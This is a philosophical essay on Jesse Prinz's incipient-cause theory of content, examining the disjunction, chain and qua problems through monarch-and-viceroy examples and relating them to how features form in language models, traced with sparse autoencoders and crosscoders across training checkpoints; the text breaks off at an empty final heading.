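# Prinz's incipient-cause theory of content and the formation of features in language models

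## What are causal theories of content, and what is a feature in a language model?

Causal theories of content are theories in the philosophy of mind that try to explain why a thought or concept is about one thing and not another, such as why a person's concept of a dog is about dogs and not cats. They all start from the idea that things cause thoughts about them, as when dogs cause people to have dog thoughts. The word "content" has other uses, but here it means referential content, which is the thing or kind of thing that a concept picks out.

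The main older idea was that a thought is about whatever it resembles. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Causal Theories of Mental Content* traces the move away from resemblance to a 1977 paper by Dennis Stampe, who asked what makes a photograph a picture of Judy when Judy has an identical twin, Trudy. The photograph looks just as much like Trudy, but it is of Judy because she was in front of the camera.

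A causal theory of content may appeal to causes, laws and probabilities, but not to meaning or to what a thought "refers to", since these are what it has to explain. Causal theories also concern content that does not depend on convention. The sign "%" means percent because people have settled on that use, whereas a thought about percentages seems to need no such agreement. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, these theories presuppose that a purely physical system can have content, so anyone who built a computer that really thinks would have to give some of its parts content through physical conditions alone.

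### Why "whatever causes it" fails

The simplest causal theory is that a concept means whatever causes it to become active. Each such activation is called a tokening. Artiga (2014), in *Prinz's Naturalistic Theory of Intentional Content*, uses a concept of snakes to show two problems with this theory. Snakes activate the concept, but so do lizards, and so does a wooden stick at dusk. The concept would therefore mean "snake or lizard or stick". A walker who jumps back from the stick would also have made no mistake, because sticks would be among the things the concept is about. Artiga treats these problems as separate because a theory could allow for some errors and still include far too many things in a concept's content.

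In 1984, Jerry Fodor gave the difficulty its best-known form, the disjunction problem. Suppose that dogs cause tokenings of a concept, and that foxes do too in poor light. We would naturally say that the concept means "dog" and that the foxes cause errors, but we could equally say that it means "dog or fox" and that nobody has erred. We can redescribe any mistake this way, as a correct use of a broader concept. The causal theorist needs a reason to prefer the narrower reading that doesn't already assume the concept is of dogs.

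An early suggestion, which goes back to Stampe, was to count only the causes that operate under normal conditions, such as good light and a short distance. This rules out many of the foxes, but not the unwanted causes that lie between the dog and the thought. Light from the dog forms an image on the retina, the image sets off nerve signals, and the signals lead to the tokening, in good light as well as bad. A theory therefore has to specify why the concept refers to the dog and not to a later link in the causal chain, such as the image on the retina. This is the chain problem, also known as the distality or stopping problem.

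Solving one of these two problems doesn't necessarily solve the other. In *Disjunction and Distality*, Roche and Sober examined 8 basic theories that define content purely by the probabilities connecting causes and mental states, along with 240 hybrids of them. None solved both problems. This result covers only theories of that type, so it leaves open whether a theory that also used other facts, such as how the concept arose, would do better.

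The third difficulty can arise without a misleading or intermediate cause. John sees a monarch butterfly in perfect light and forms a concept of monarchs. The animal is also a butterfly and an insect, so whenever a monarch causes a tokening of his concept, a butterfly and an insect cause it as well. Philosophers call this the qua problem, from the Latin for "as", because it is unclear whether the animal caused the concept as a monarch, as a butterfly or as an insect. Inspecting the cause more closely won't settle this, because the same animal belongs to all three kinds.

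Causal theorists differ mainly over how to separate the causes that fix content from other causes. Some appeal to functions that natural selection has given to mental states, others to functions that an individual acquires by learning, and Fodor to the way some causal laws depend on others. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, no approach has won general agreement. Jesse Prinz adds a condition about a concept's history. He holds that a concept refers to a kind if things of that kind reliably cause it and one of them caused it to form. He calls that original cause the incipient cause.

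We usually can't identify the incipient cause of a human concept, because nobody has a record of the moment when, for example, a child's concept of dogs formed. Developers of language models, by contrast, can save copies of a model throughout its training and keep the text it was trained on. But to ask Prinz's question about a language model, we need something inside the model that could serve as a concept.

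### How a language model learns

A language model is a program that predicts text. It reads and predicts tokens, which are words or parts of words. Given the words "So long and thanks for", an example from the textbook *Speech and Language Processing* (Jurafsky and Martin, 2026), a model assigns every token in its vocabulary a probability of coming next. It might assign 0.44 to "all", 0.33 to "the", 0.15 to "your" and 0.08 to "that".

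What the model predicts depends on its weights, a very large set of adjustable numbers. These start out random, so the first predictions are useless. Training improves them by comparing each prediction with the token that actually comes next in the text. The measure of error, or loss, is the negative logarithm of the probability that the model gave to the correct token:

loss = −log p(correct next token)

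If "all" comes next, the loss in the example is about 0.82 (using natural logarithms). If "that" comes next, which the model gave a probability of only 0.08, the loss is about 2.53. The training program averages the loss over a batch of text and works out which small change to each weight would reduce that average. It then changes all the weights slightly in those directions and moves on to the next batch. This procedure is called gradient descent.

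Two details of this procedure matter for a causal theory of content. First, nobody tells the model what any word means, since the right answer at every position is simply the next token in the text. Second, each change to the weights depends on a whole batch, so it is hard to attribute the change to a single sentence, let alone to a single thing that a sentence describes. The first and largest stage of training, pretraining, consists of next-token prediction on text from web pages, books, encyclopedias and similar sources. Developers usually add later stages that teach a model to follow instructions and to give answers people prefer.

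### What a feature is

A trained model's weights stay fixed while it processes text, but its activations, the numbers that its layers compute, change from one text to the next. At each token, each layer produces a long list of these numbers, which we can treat as a point in a space with one dimension for each number.

Often an entry doesn't stand for one recognisable thing, and it may be high for several unrelated kinds of text. A common explanation is the superposition hypothesis. *Sparse Crosscoders for Cross-Layer Features and Model Diffing* (Lindsey, Templeton and colleagues, 2024) describes it as the idea that a network represents more features than it has neurons. A network can do this if most features correspond to partly overlapping combinations of many neurons.

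A feature, on this picture, is a direction in the space of activations that becomes active on a recognisable set of inputs. One feature might be active on text about dogs, another on the second half of a quotation. The set of inputs on which a feature is active, together with how strongly it is active on each, is its firing profile. An occasion on which the feature becomes active is the nearest counterpart to the tokening of a concept. (Tokening in this sense has nothing to do with tokens of text.)

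To find these directions, researchers use a sparse autoencoder, a small separate network that takes in the model's activations and tries to reproduce them from a short list of ingredients. Suppose x is the list of activations at one token. *Discovering Millions of Interpretable Features with Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) sets out the two steps, which in slightly simplified notation are:

f = σ(Ex + b)

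x̂ = Df + c

To encode x, the autoencoder multiplies it by a learned matrix, E, adds a list of constants, b, and applies a simple function, σ, that typically turns every negative result into zero. The result, f, has one entry for each feature and usually far more entries than x. To decode f, the autoencoder multiplies it by another learned matrix, D, and adds a list of constants, c. This gives x̂, the attempted copy of x. Each column of D is the direction for one feature. If only the 7th and 90th features are active, with strengths 3 and 0.5, then x̂ is 3 times the 7th column plus 0.5 times the 90th, plus c.

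An autoencoder with that many entries could copy its input in all sorts of uninformative ways, so its training includes a penalty for using them. *Latent Terms* (2026) gives the standard form of the loss:

loss = ‖x − x̂‖² + λ‖f‖₁

The first part measures how far the copy is from the original. The second adds up the strengths of all the active features, and the number λ sets the weight of that sum. The total is therefore lowest when a few features describe each activation well. The language model does not change during this process.

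The autoencoder finds directions but doesn't label them. *Navigating the Concept Space of Language Models* (2026) mentions two ways to interpret them: reading the inputs that activate a feature most strongly, and intervening on the model along the feature's direction to see what happens. *Position* (2025) defines a feature as interpretable if its values correspond to the presence or absence of a single concept, where a concept is something that researchers can describe in ordinary language. That is a reasonable working standard, but a weak guide to content in the philosophers' sense. If a researcher reads twenty passages about dogs and labels the feature "dogs", the label describes the passages, but the feature could be about the animals or about the word "dog" and the words that usually appear near it.

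### Following a feature through training

A checkpoint is a copy of a model's weights saved at some step of training. Pythia, a family of models built for research, has 154 public checkpoints per model, from step 0, before any learning, to step 143,000. Fitting a separate sparse autoencoder to each checkpoint makes it hard to follow one feature through training. Each autoencoder numbers its features independently, and *Learning to Read Out* (2026) points out that two autoencoders learn partly different features even when they differ only in the random numbers they start from. A feature that seems to vanish between two checkpoints may therefore still be in the model, but missing from the second autoencoder.

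A crosscoder avoids the matching. It is a sparse autoencoder that works on several sets of activations at once and describes them with one shared list of features. Lindsey and colleagues, at the AI company Anthropic, introduced it mainly to follow features across the layers of a model. Ge, Shu and colleagues (2025), in *Evolution of Concepts in Language Model Pre-Training*, adapted it to checkpoints. They feed the same text to every checkpoint, which gives activations x₁, x₂ and so on for each token, and then compute:

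f = σ(E₁x₁ + E₂x₂ + … + b)

x̂ₜ = Dₜf + cₜ

The encoder combines the evidence from all checkpoints into one set of feature strengths, f. Each checkpoint t has its own decoder Dₜ, so a feature can point in one direction early in training and another later. The length of a feature's column in Dₜ, its decoder norm, indicates how strongly the feature is present at that checkpoint. This works because the penalty now multiplies a feature's strength by its decoder norm at each checkpoint. If a feature plays no part in the model at step 500, a long column there would add to the penalty and make the copy less accurate, so training shrinks it almost to zero. A plot of the decoder norm against training steps shows when the feature appears, grows or fades.

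As Lindsey and colleagues explain, a crosscoder treats a feature as the same feature if it is active on the same data, even if its direction changes. Since f is shared, each feature in the design of Ge and colleagues has a single firing profile for the whole of training. This makes it harder to study a feature's origins, because the crosscoder can show when the feature gains strength but can't directly show it responding to one thing at first and to something else later. Such a change would more likely appear as one feature fading while another grows. *Crosscoding Through Time* (2025) looks for these replacements by training crosscoders on two or three checkpoints at a time and separating features specific to one checkpoint from those shared by several.

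We can use these tools to ask what first caused a feature that formed from text, as Prinz asks what first caused a concept. The answer matters if the first cause of a representation helps to fix its content. Consider a feature that is active on text about dogs. People saw dogs and wrote about them, and some of that writing ended up in the training text. A long series of small changes to the weights then made the model better at predicting the words that appeared near "dog". Every step in this chain helped to produce the feature, but dogs affected the weights only through what people wrote.

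## Why does Prinz look to the first cause of a concept?

Prinz's condition about a concept's history developed from two earlier causal theories, one by Fred Dretske and one by Jerry Fodor. Both make content depend on lawlike links between things and concepts, and both have trouble with look-alikes. If John can't tell two kinds of butterfly apart, and a law connects one kind to his concept, a similar law probably connects the other kind to it too. Prinz proposed deciding between the two by which kind actually caused John to acquire the concept.

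### Dretske's learning period

Dretske (1983), in *Précis of Knowledge and the Flow of Information*, a summary of his 1981 book, builds content out of information. A signal r carries the information that a thing s is F if

P(s is F | r, k) = 1, while P(s is F | k) < 1

where k is whatever the receiver already knows. A fuel gauge carries the information that there is petrol in the tank only if, given the reading, there must be some. Dretske won't accept a probability below 1. If someone draws a ball from a bag of 94 red balls and 6 white ones, red is a good bet, but nobody can know from the mixture alone that the ball is red. He sees no reason to say that they have the information either.

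Information in this sense is never false, so Dretske needs to explain how thoughts can be. He compares a concept to a symbol on a map. Blue ink means water because mapmakers use it to carry information about water, and it still means water where a mapmaker has put a lake in the wrong place. Nobody assigns such a role to a brain state, but Dretske thinks a brain state can acquire one through learning. A teacher shows a child birds and other animals and corrects the child's answers until a state of the child's brain responds consistently to birds. This state is the child's concept, and its content is the information it developed to carry. If the child later sees an airplane and says "bird", the concept still means "bird" and the child has made a mistake.

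All water contains oxygen atoms, so why doesn't a child who learns about water acquire a concept of oxygen-containing stuff? Dretske suggests testing the child with rust or air. The child won't take them for water even though they contain oxygen, so the child can't have learned to respond to the presence of oxygen. This test depends on what the child would do with new samples, not only on the samples the teacher used.

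The same kind of test causes trouble when the new sample is a look-alike. Fodor argued along these lines in *Semantics, Wisconsin style* (1984), and the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy gives a version with dogs and foxes. A student finishes her training on dogs and immediately afterwards mistakes a fox for a dog. She would have made the same mistake if the fox had appeared just before the training ended. So she acquired a state that either animal would have activated. By Dretske's own standard, that state never carried the information that a dog was there, but at most that a dog or a fox was. A causal theory can't reply that the teacher meant to teach her about dogs, because that would explain the content of one person's concept by the content of another person's intentions.

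Dretske might avoid this problem by setting the probability of a fox at 0 if no fox could have come near the training. He already does this for possibilities he treats as irrelevant, such as a perfectly normal adult hallucinating an entire football game. But a fox is not a far-fetched possibility, and the student met one as soon as she finished training.

Fodor also doubted that there is a principled point at which learning stops, and small children's speech gives his doubt some support. According to Ferreira and Xu (2020), children typically overextend words, using them for too many things, between the ages of 1 and 2.5. They cite the psychologist Lev Vygotsky's classic example of a child who first said "quah" for a duck in a pond and then used the word for other things. Another psychologist, Carolyn Mervis, found that young children applied "duck" to swans and toys. If these children are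 still learning, swans and toys have actually caused their duck concept during the learning period, and Dretske would have to include them in its content.

I would put less weight on this evidence than on the fox, because it concerns words.

A child who has no word for swans may call one a "duck" while seeing that the bird is different, and Ferreira and Xu themselves link overextension partly to the pressure to communicate. The fox example doesn't depend on how anyone uses a word.

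### Fodor's actual-cause requirement

Fodor's own theory does without a learning period. Mariano, in *Double Disjunctivitis*, lists the conditions from Fodor's 1990 book *A Theory of Content and Other Essays*, which in slightly simplified form are as follows. A concept means X if:

1. It is a law that Xs cause tokenings of the concept.
2. Xs have actually caused some of its tokenings.
3. If any other kind of thing actually causes tokenings, it does so only because Xs do, and not the other way round.
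4. Things that are not Xs have actually caused some tokenings.

Condition 3 is the most important. Foxes cause dog thoughts only because people mistake them for dogs. If dogs stopped causing these thoughts, foxes would stop too, but if people learned to recognise foxes, dogs would still cause dog thoughts. Fodor calls this one-way relation asymmetric dependence.

Fodor requires the dependence to hold at a single time, so it doesn't matter which link came first. He left history out because of cases like Pavlov's experiments, where a bell makes a dog salivate only because food did so earlier, yet salivation isn't a thought about food. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy adds the odd case of someone who comes to apply a concept to dogs only by observing foxes, and assumes we wouldn't want the concept to mean "fox". But on Prinz's theory, it is a concept of foxes if an encounter with a fox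 produced the concept and foxes still reliably activate it.

Fodor also needs the word "actually" in his conditions because of a case from the philosopher Hilary Putnam. Putnam imagined a planet, Twin Earth, that is just like ours except that the clear liquid in its rivers and seas is another compound, XYZ, instead of H₂O. If XYZ were here, it would cause thoughts about water as readily as H₂O does, and not because H₂O does. It would therefore break condition 3 if that condition covered merely possible causes. Fodor can leave XYZ out because it has never made anyone on Earth think of water, but he couldn't if it came to Earth and did so.

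### Prinz's two conditions

In *Furnishing the Mind* (2002), Prinz tries to revive the empiricist view, which goes back to John Locke, that all our concepts come from experience. He identifies concepts with detectors, which are structured mechanisms built from stored perceptions. He calls them proxytypes because they stand in for a category when we think about it. According to a review essay in *Philosophical Books*, also called *Furnishing the Mind* (2006), Prinz arrived at this view by accepting part of Fodor's theory and rejecting another. He thought Fodor was right to explain reference by lawlike relations, but that Fodor's concepts, which have no internal structure, couldn't explain how people learn concepts or sort things into categories.

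A detector responds to appearances, so one that responds to monarchs will also respond to anything that looks enough like a monarch. Prinz therefore can't treat look-alikes as rare exceptions. He deals with them partly by giving each concept two sorts of content. Its cognitive content is the set of appearances it detects. Its intentional content is the thing or kind it refers to, which is what "content" has meant here so far. Prinz (2000) had already drawn this distinction in *The duality of content*, calling the first sort "nominal content". People on Earth and Twin Earth have water concepts with the same cognitive content, because H₂O and XYZ look and taste the same, but their concepts refer to different liquids.

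Prinz's conditions for reference are on page 251 of the book. X is the intentional content of a concept C if:

- **IC1:** Xs nomologically covary with tokenings of C.
- **IC2:** An X was the incipient cause of C.

He defines nomological covariance on page 241. Xs nomologically covary with a concept C when, other things being equal, they cause tokenings of C in all nearby possible worlds where the person has that concept. A possible world is a way things could have been, and the nearby ones differ only slightly from the way things are. In Artiga's example, trees would still cause tokenings of our concept of trees if they were a little taller or had a different colour, or if our eyes worked slightly differently.

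Artiga points out that IC1 doesn't depend on how often Xs have actually caused the concept, or on what else causes it. Someone who has seen one monarch butterfly and a thousand viceroys, which look very similar, can still have a concept that meets IC1 for monarchs. Fodor's condition 3, by contrast, depends on how each cause compares with its rivals.

The 2000 paper's definition is stricter than the book's because it also requires Xs to cause tokenings in virtue of being Xs. Prinz explained this as meaning that either the thing wouldn't have caused the tokening if it hadn't been an X, or nothing else about the situation was sufficient to cause it.

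In IC2, the incipient cause is whatever actually caused the first tokenings of the concept (p. 250). Artiga describes it slightly differently, as whatever caused the concept to form. These are normally the same, since the butterfly that gives John his concept is also the first to activate it, but they could differ if a concept were innate. Artiga (2012) traces the condition to the 2000 paper and to Dretske's learning period. Another model was Saul Kripke's account of names, on which "Aristotle" refers to the man first given the name, even if most of what later speakers believe about him is false.

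Prinz needs IC2 to be about what actually happened. If it covered anything that could have given John his concept, the concept's content would again include look-alikes, since a viceroy could easily have flown past first. Requiring an X to be the first cause in every nearby world would be too strict, as Artiga notes, because in many worlds something other than a tree gives a person the concept of trees. Actual history avoids both problems, since only one of the two species was there when John's concept formed.

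### Monarchs and viceroys

As a boy, John sees a monarch butterfly in the garden and forms a concept. Years later a viceroy lands on his sleeve, and he thinks it is the same kind of butterfly. He seems to be mistaken, and a theory of content should be able to explain why.

Dretske's theory has difficulty with this. A viceroy would have activated John's concept at any point while he was learning it, so the concept carries only the information that a monarch or a viceroy is present. On this theory, John's thought about the butterfly on his sleeve is true. He never saw a viceroy as a boy, but that makes no difference as long as one could have come into the garden.

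On Fodor's theory, the meaning of John's monarch concept depends on whether he has met a viceroy. Until he does, viceroys have no actual effect on the concept, so condition 3 does not apply to them. Once he has met one, the link between viceroys and the concept must depend on the link between monarchs and the concept, and not the reverse. But John responds to both species because of the same orange and black wings. Any change that stopped monarchs from activating the concept would also stop viceroys, and vice versa, so each link depends on the other. Prinz objects that the concept then becomes disjunctive and means "monarch or viceroy", so an encounter that ought to be John's first mistake would change his concept and no longer count as a mistake.

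On Prinz's theory, both species pass IC1, because both would reliably activate the concept in nearby worlds, but only monarchs pass IC2. John therefore makes a mistake when he applies the concept to the viceroy on his sleeve, and he makes the same mistake with every later viceroy, however many he sees.

On Prinz's theory, content depends partly on luck. If a viceroy had reached the garden first, John would have had a concept of viceroys, with the same cognitive content, and would have been wrong whenever he applied it to a monarch. Artiga finds it implausible that such a chance event should determine what a concept means. But most philosophers already accept some luck of this kind. John's water thoughts are about H₂O because he grew up on Earth, which he didn't choose. The butterfly case is harder to accept because his concept depends on one afternoon, whereas growing up on Earth involves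 thousands of encounters with water.

### What the first cause can and cannot exclude

IC2 covers several problems that other theories handle separately. Some involve stray causes, such as a blow to the head, a dose of LSD or an electrode in the brain, that might activate a person's concept of dogs. The philosophers Fred Adams and Ken Aizawa used such cases against Fodor, because an electrode would presumably activate the concept whether or not dogs ever did, which violates condition 3. Prinz can rule out these causes without defining normal conditions, because none of them gave the person the concept.

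Prinz treats Twin Earth the same way. XYZ would cause our water thoughts if it were here, but it had no part in how we came to have them. If John travelled to Twin Earth and called the liquid in a glass there "water", he would be wrong, while his twin would be right to think the corresponding thought, because the twin's concept began with XYZ. The same rule covers look-alikes that we do meet. The *Furnishing the Mind* review mentions gin, which can make someone think of water although the concept doesn't refer to gin.

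However, IC2 would work badly on its own. The monarch helped cause John's concept that afternoon, but so did the sunlight on its wings, the image on his retina and perhaps a parent who pointed. IC1 rules out some of these causes, because neither sunlight nor his parents reliably make John think of monarchs.

Prinz describes this division of labour on pages 250 and 251. Covariance determines what sort of concept something is and which look-alikes it would respond to, and history then selects from this limited set. For John's concept, the candidates come out like this:

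| Candidate | Does it reliably cause the concept (IC1)? | Did it help to start the concept (IC2)? |
|---|---|---|
| Monarchs | Yes | Yes |
| Viceroys | Yes | No |
| Blows to the head | No | No |
| Sunlight | No | Yes |
| Retinal images of monarchs | Disputed | Yes |
| Butterflies in general | Disputed | Yes |

Appealing to a concept's origin doesn't solve the chain problem, because it can't exclude the retinal image, which was part of that origin too. The monarch in the garden caused John's concept by way of a retinal image, and if either counts as the more immediate cause, it is the image.

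If the concept is about monarchs and not about images of them, that must be because of IC1. IC1 must also exclude butterflies in general, since the monarch that started the concept was also a butterfly. Whether the covariance that IC1 requires can exclude these candidates is a separate question, and much of the theory depends on it. IC2 can decide between kinds that have no members in common. No butterfly is both a monarch and a viceroy, so only one of the two species can have supplied the butterfly that started John's concept.

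### Jade and unicorns

Sometimes we want a concept to cover two kinds that look alike. Jade, for example, is two minerals, jadeite and nephrite, which nobody could tell apart for a long time. Most of us would say that both are jade. But if the first piece a person saw was jadeite, IC2 seems to imply that her concept refers only to jadeite and that she is wrong whenever she applies it to nephrite.

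Fodor's theory also has trouble here. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, the jadeite link and the nephrite link depend on each other, so the concept can't mean jadeite or nephrite. It can't mean "jade" in the broad sense either, because breaking the link to one of the minerals would break the link to jade.

According to Artiga, Prinz replies that a deferential concept, one whose meaning other people have already fixed, belongs to a community and can have more than one incipient cause. Some people first encountered jadeite and others nephrite, so the shared concept of jade can refer to both.

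This gives the right answer for jade but a less secure one for the butterflies. In a large community, some people will have met a viceroy first and mistaken it for a monarch. If their first encounters count too, the shared concept of monarchs ought to cover viceroys. Prinz could count only the people who introduced the concept, but then the concept of jade covers both minerals only if those people had come across both.

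The reply also doesn't work for someone who forms a concept alone. Artiga imagines a person who applies one concept to two kinds of tree and has never heard anyone talk about either. He thinks the concept clearly covers both, whereas IC2 allows only the kind that first caused it. Saying that its first cause was a "tree of kind A or kind B" would bring back the disjunction problem, because by the same reasoning the first cause of our water concept was "H₂O or XYZ".

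Unicorns raise the opposite difficulty, because they have never caused anything. The concept of a unicorn therefore can't meet IC2 and has no referent. That seems right, but thinking about a unicorn is still different from thinking about a dragon, which doesn't exist either. Artiga notes that Prinz offers his two conditions for the great majority of concepts and leaves room for others to get their content in a different way.

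Prinz's wider theory suggests how empty concepts can differ even though they all refer to nothing. He holds that concepts are copies of perceptual representations or combinations of such copies, so a person could build a unicorn concept from concepts of horses and horns, each of which had a real first cause. The unicorn and dragon concepts would then differ in their parts and in their cognitive content, since different appearances would activate them. This account is better than dropping IC2 for empty concepts and saying that they refer to whatever would activate them. A horse with a false horn would activate the unicorn concept just as well as a unicorn would, and without IC2 the theory could not use the concept's history to separate the two.

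## Can covariance pick out one kind and exclude nearer causes?

The first cause of John's concept doesn't settle whether it refers to monarchs, butterflies or images on his retina, so Prinz has to rely on covariance, the condition that Xs cause tokenings of the concept in all nearby worlds where John has it. Artiga notes that Prinz sometimes seems to regard covariance as enough to settle what a concept refers to.

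Covariance seems to distinguish monarchs from both butterflies in general and the retinal images monarchs produce. In a nearby world where the garden has only cabbage whites, butterflies fly past John all summer without activating his monarch concept. Being a butterfly isn't enough to activate it, whereas being a monarch usually is. The retinal image a monarch produces varies with its distance, its angle and the light, and would also change if John's eyes were slightly different. Monarchs would still activate the concept through all these changes, but no single image would be present every time.

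### Every monarch is a butterfly

Artiga thinks the argument about butterflies fails because of the qua problem. Every monarch is a butterfly, in other worlds as well as this one, so if monarchs meet both of Prinz's conditions, butterflies do too, and so do insects and animals. Things that merely look like monarchs also seem to meet them. The concept would then mean "monarch or butterfly or insect", and so on. We could accept that John has a broader concept than we thought only if we also gave up our concepts of trees, water and gold, because the argument works for any concept.

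The objection depends on how we read "Xs cause tokenings". If it means that some Xs do, Artiga is right, since the monarchs in each world are butterflies that activate the concept. If it means that Xs in general do, whichever X is present, then butterflies don't meet the condition, because cabbage whites don't activate John's concept. Prinz needs this stronger reading, which also better fits the idea of a reliable cause.

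But the stronger reading allows kinds that are too narrow. Suppose John's first monarch was female. Any female monarch would activate his concept, and a female monarch started it, so "female monarch" meets both conditions. John would then be wrong every time he applied the concept to a male. Prinz could reply that a concept refers to the broadest kind whose members all activate it, but that kind is the class of things that look like monarchs, which includes viceroys. The first monarch also belongs to that class, so the first cause would not exclude viceroys, which is what Prinz introduced it to do.

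### Kinds, appearances and individuals

Prinz therefore needs to separate monarchs from things that look like monarchs. On pages 242 and 243 of *Furnishing the Mind* he offers three tests, which he calls semantic markers:

- A concept is a **kind concept** if Xs would still cause tokenings of it had they looked different.
- It is an **appearance concept** if Xs would not cause tokenings of it had they always looked different.
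- It is an **individual concept** if, among several objects that look exactly like X, at most one would cause tokenings of it.

If monarchs had blue wings, someone with a concept of the species should still apply it to them, but a costume designer who only cares about the orange and black pattern would not apply theirs. The individual test fits Stampe's twins, because a friend of Judy's who met Judy and Trudy together would take at most one of them to be Judy.

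Even when a concept refers to a kind, Prinz says it also has nominal content, a second sort of reference to things that look alike. For John's concept, these include monarchs, viceroys and perhaps a well-made puppet. This explains why John's mistake about the viceroy is so natural, since the viceroy belongs to the concept's nominal content but not to its intentional content. It doesn't explain why the intentional content is the species rather than the look. Artiga also suspects that any full account of nominal content would depend on an account of reference and inherit its problems.

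He objects that the tests are new conditions, although Prinz presents them as refinements of the covariance condition. That condition concerns only nearby worlds, and a world where monarchs look different might be distant. He also objects that the tests are too coarse. Monarchs, butterflies and insects are all natural kinds, so a test can show that John has a kind concept without showing which kind it is a concept of.

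### Artiga's repair

Artiga then tries to improve the tests on Prinz's behalf. For any X and Y that both meet Prinz's two conditions, the revised test looks at the nearest worlds where John has the concept and Xs are not Ys. The concept refers to Xs if and only if Xs still activate it in those worlds.

We test "butterfly" against "monarch" by looking at worlds that have butterflies but no monarchs. If John's concept stays inactive there, it isn't a concept of butterflies. We test "monarch" against "monarch-looking thing" by looking at worlds where monarchs don't look as they do in ours. We can't test "monarch" against "butterfly", because that would require a monarch that wasn't a butterfly, and Artiga suggests that monarchs may be butterflies in every possible world. But this needn't matter if the other comparisons eliminate the wrong candidates.

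Artiga objects that a world without monarchs may still have viceroys, which are butterflies that John would still take for monarchs. By the repaired test, John's concept would refer to butterflies. Prinz can discount mistakes in the actual world because only the first cause counts, but he has no similar way to discount mistakes in other worlds. Requiring the right kind to be the first cause there too would be too strict. Counting only the most frequent cause wouldn't work either, because in some nearby worlds viceroys and toys might activate the concept all the time.

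This is less damaging than Artiga suggests, at least for butterflies. On the stronger reading of "Xs cause tokenings", a few viceroys activating the concept doesn't mean that butterflies in general do, and most butterflies in these worlds don't. A broader kind whose members all look alike is a bigger problem for the repair. Suppose monarchs belonged to a genus in which every species had the same wings. In worlds without monarchs, every member of that genus would still activate John's concept, and the test would wrongly imply that it referred to the genus.

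### Causing a thought "in virtue of" being a monarch

A possible answer is Prinz's stricter 2000 definition, which includes the phrase "in virtue of being Xs". If monarchs activate John's concept in virtue of being monarchs, not in virtue of being butterflies, then viceroys in other worlds no longer matter.

Artiga objects that if Prinz could use "in virtue of" without explaining it, he would need neither covariance nor the first cause. Prinz could just say that a concept refers to whatever causes it in virtue of being that thing. Prinz does explain the phrase, partly by asking whether the thing would still have caused the tokening if it hadn't been an X. But Artiga thinks that both monarchs and butterflies meet the requirement as Prinz explains it, since some butterflies that are not monarchs also activate the concept.

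The explanation may even favour the wrong candidate. Suppose a monarch lands on John's sleeve and he recognises it. If the most likely alternative was a viceroy, his concept would have become active even if the animal hadn't been a monarch, so the monarch didn't activate it in virtue of being a monarch. If the animal hadn't been a butterfly, the concept would probably have stayed inactive.

Balthazar's *Distal Content in Informational Teleosemantics* sets out a more careful version of the idea, from the philosopher Karen Neander. Suppose an event that is both D and Q causes an effect. It does so in virtue of being D, and not in virtue of being Q, if it would still have caused the effect had it been D without being Q, and would not have done so had it been Q without being D. Neander applies this to T5(2) cells in a toad's midbrain, whose activity usually leads the toad to try to catch prey.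 A small strip of cardboard activates them if it moves lengthwise, as a worm does, but food with the wrong shape or movement does not. The cells therefore respond to a worm in virtue of its shape and movement, and not in virtue of its being food.

The same test would give a result Prinz doesn't want if we applied it to John. A painted puppet would activate his concept, and a monarch with bleached wings probably wouldn't, so monarchs activate it in virtue of their wing pattern. Neander accepts that the toad's cells represent something small, elongated and moving. Prinz could say something similar about nominal content, but he also wants John's concept to refer to a species. The "in virtue of" test can't establish that it does, so he still needs the test for kind concepts.

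### Is the explanation circular?

Artiga's other objection concerns what makes claims about nearby worlds true. If Barack Obama had lost the 2012 election, Mitt Romney would have become president. This is true because of facts about the actual world, such as who was running and how elections work. Some fact about the actual world must also make it true that trees would activate our concept of trees in nearby worlds. Artiga says it is plausible that this fact is that the concept already means "tree". If so, Prinz can't use the claim about nearby worlds to explain the concept's meaning, because the claim's truth depends on that meaning. Artiga suspects that Fodor's theory has the same problem, along with every other theory that explains content by what would have happened.

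Prinz has a good reply for the basic definition. If a concept is a detector, a tree activates it because the trunk, branches and leaves match the perceptions stored in it, and a slightly taller tree would match too. We can explain all this without appealing to meaning, just as we can explain why a smoke alarm would have gone off in a different kitchen without supposing that it has thoughts about smoke.

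But the reply creates a difficulty for the kind test. It identifies John's concept by the perceptions it stores, which make it a detector for orange and black wings, and blue monarchs wouldn't have activated that detector. By Prinz's own test, John would therefore have an appearance concept. To get the intended result, we have to suppose that in a world of blue monarchs John would have the same concept with different perceptions in it. If we then say that the concept is the same because both versions refer to monarchs, the explanation is circular after all.

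Prinz could appeal to how John revises the detector. A monarch caterpillar is a monarch, but it has stripes and no wings, so it won't activate John's concept at first. If he watches one become a butterfly, he may add the caterpillar's appearance to what he has stored and keep using the same detector. He might do the same if monarchs gradually turned blue. This is a better account of kind concepts than the bare test, but it doesn't explain why John is ready to treat the caterpillar as the same kind of animal. That readiness seems to depend on his already having a concept of a kind, and Prinz would have to describe it without mentioning what the concept refers to.

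Caterpillars also show why Prinz needs the words "other things being equal" in his definition. Artiga deletes them because he worries that any appeal to normal conditions could bring meaning back into the definition. Without them, even monarchs fail the definition on the stronger reading, since John doesn't respond to monarchs in the dark or to monarchs that are still caterpillars. Prinz can describe good light and a short distance in purely physical terms. He would find it harder to explain why a caterpillar is an exception rather than a counterexample without assuming that the concept is about the species.

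### Why the retinal image survives

The argument against retinal images at the start of this section had two parts. Monarchs keep activating the concept when the images change, and no single image is always present. Prinz's definition uses only the first part, since it requires Xs to cause tokenings but not to be present whenever a tokening occurs.

Suppose John looks at 100 monarchs in good light and his concept becomes active 98 times. One exact image, with a fixed size, angle and colouring, might activate it every time the image occurs. By this measure, the image does slightly better than the monarch. Of 100 times that something John sees activates the concept, however, monarchs might account for 90 and that exact image for only 1 or 2. The monarch does far better by this second measure, but the measure doesn't count because Prinz's covariance condition doesn't depend on a concept's other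 causes.

He could reply that the image would stop activating the concept if John's eyes were different. But John recognises monarchs at many distances and from many angles, so his detector must respond to many different images. Each of these images would probably still activate the concept if his eyes were slightly different. The flexibility that lets the concept respond to monarchs in nearby worlds also makes each image a reliable cause of the concept.

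The obvious remedy is to count the second comparison too. This might work, because some of the purely probabilistic theories that Roche and Sober examined solved the chain problem, though not the disjunction problem as well. Prinz already uses the first cause to deal with look-alikes, so he could adopt a probabilistic condition that solves only the chain problem.

But one candidate would remain, the class of all images that activate John's concept. An image from this class is present on each of the 100 occasions, and every image in it activates the concept, so the class does better than the monarch in both comparisons. The class also contains the image that helped to start the concept, so we can't exclude it by appealing to the first cause.

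### One output for many inputs

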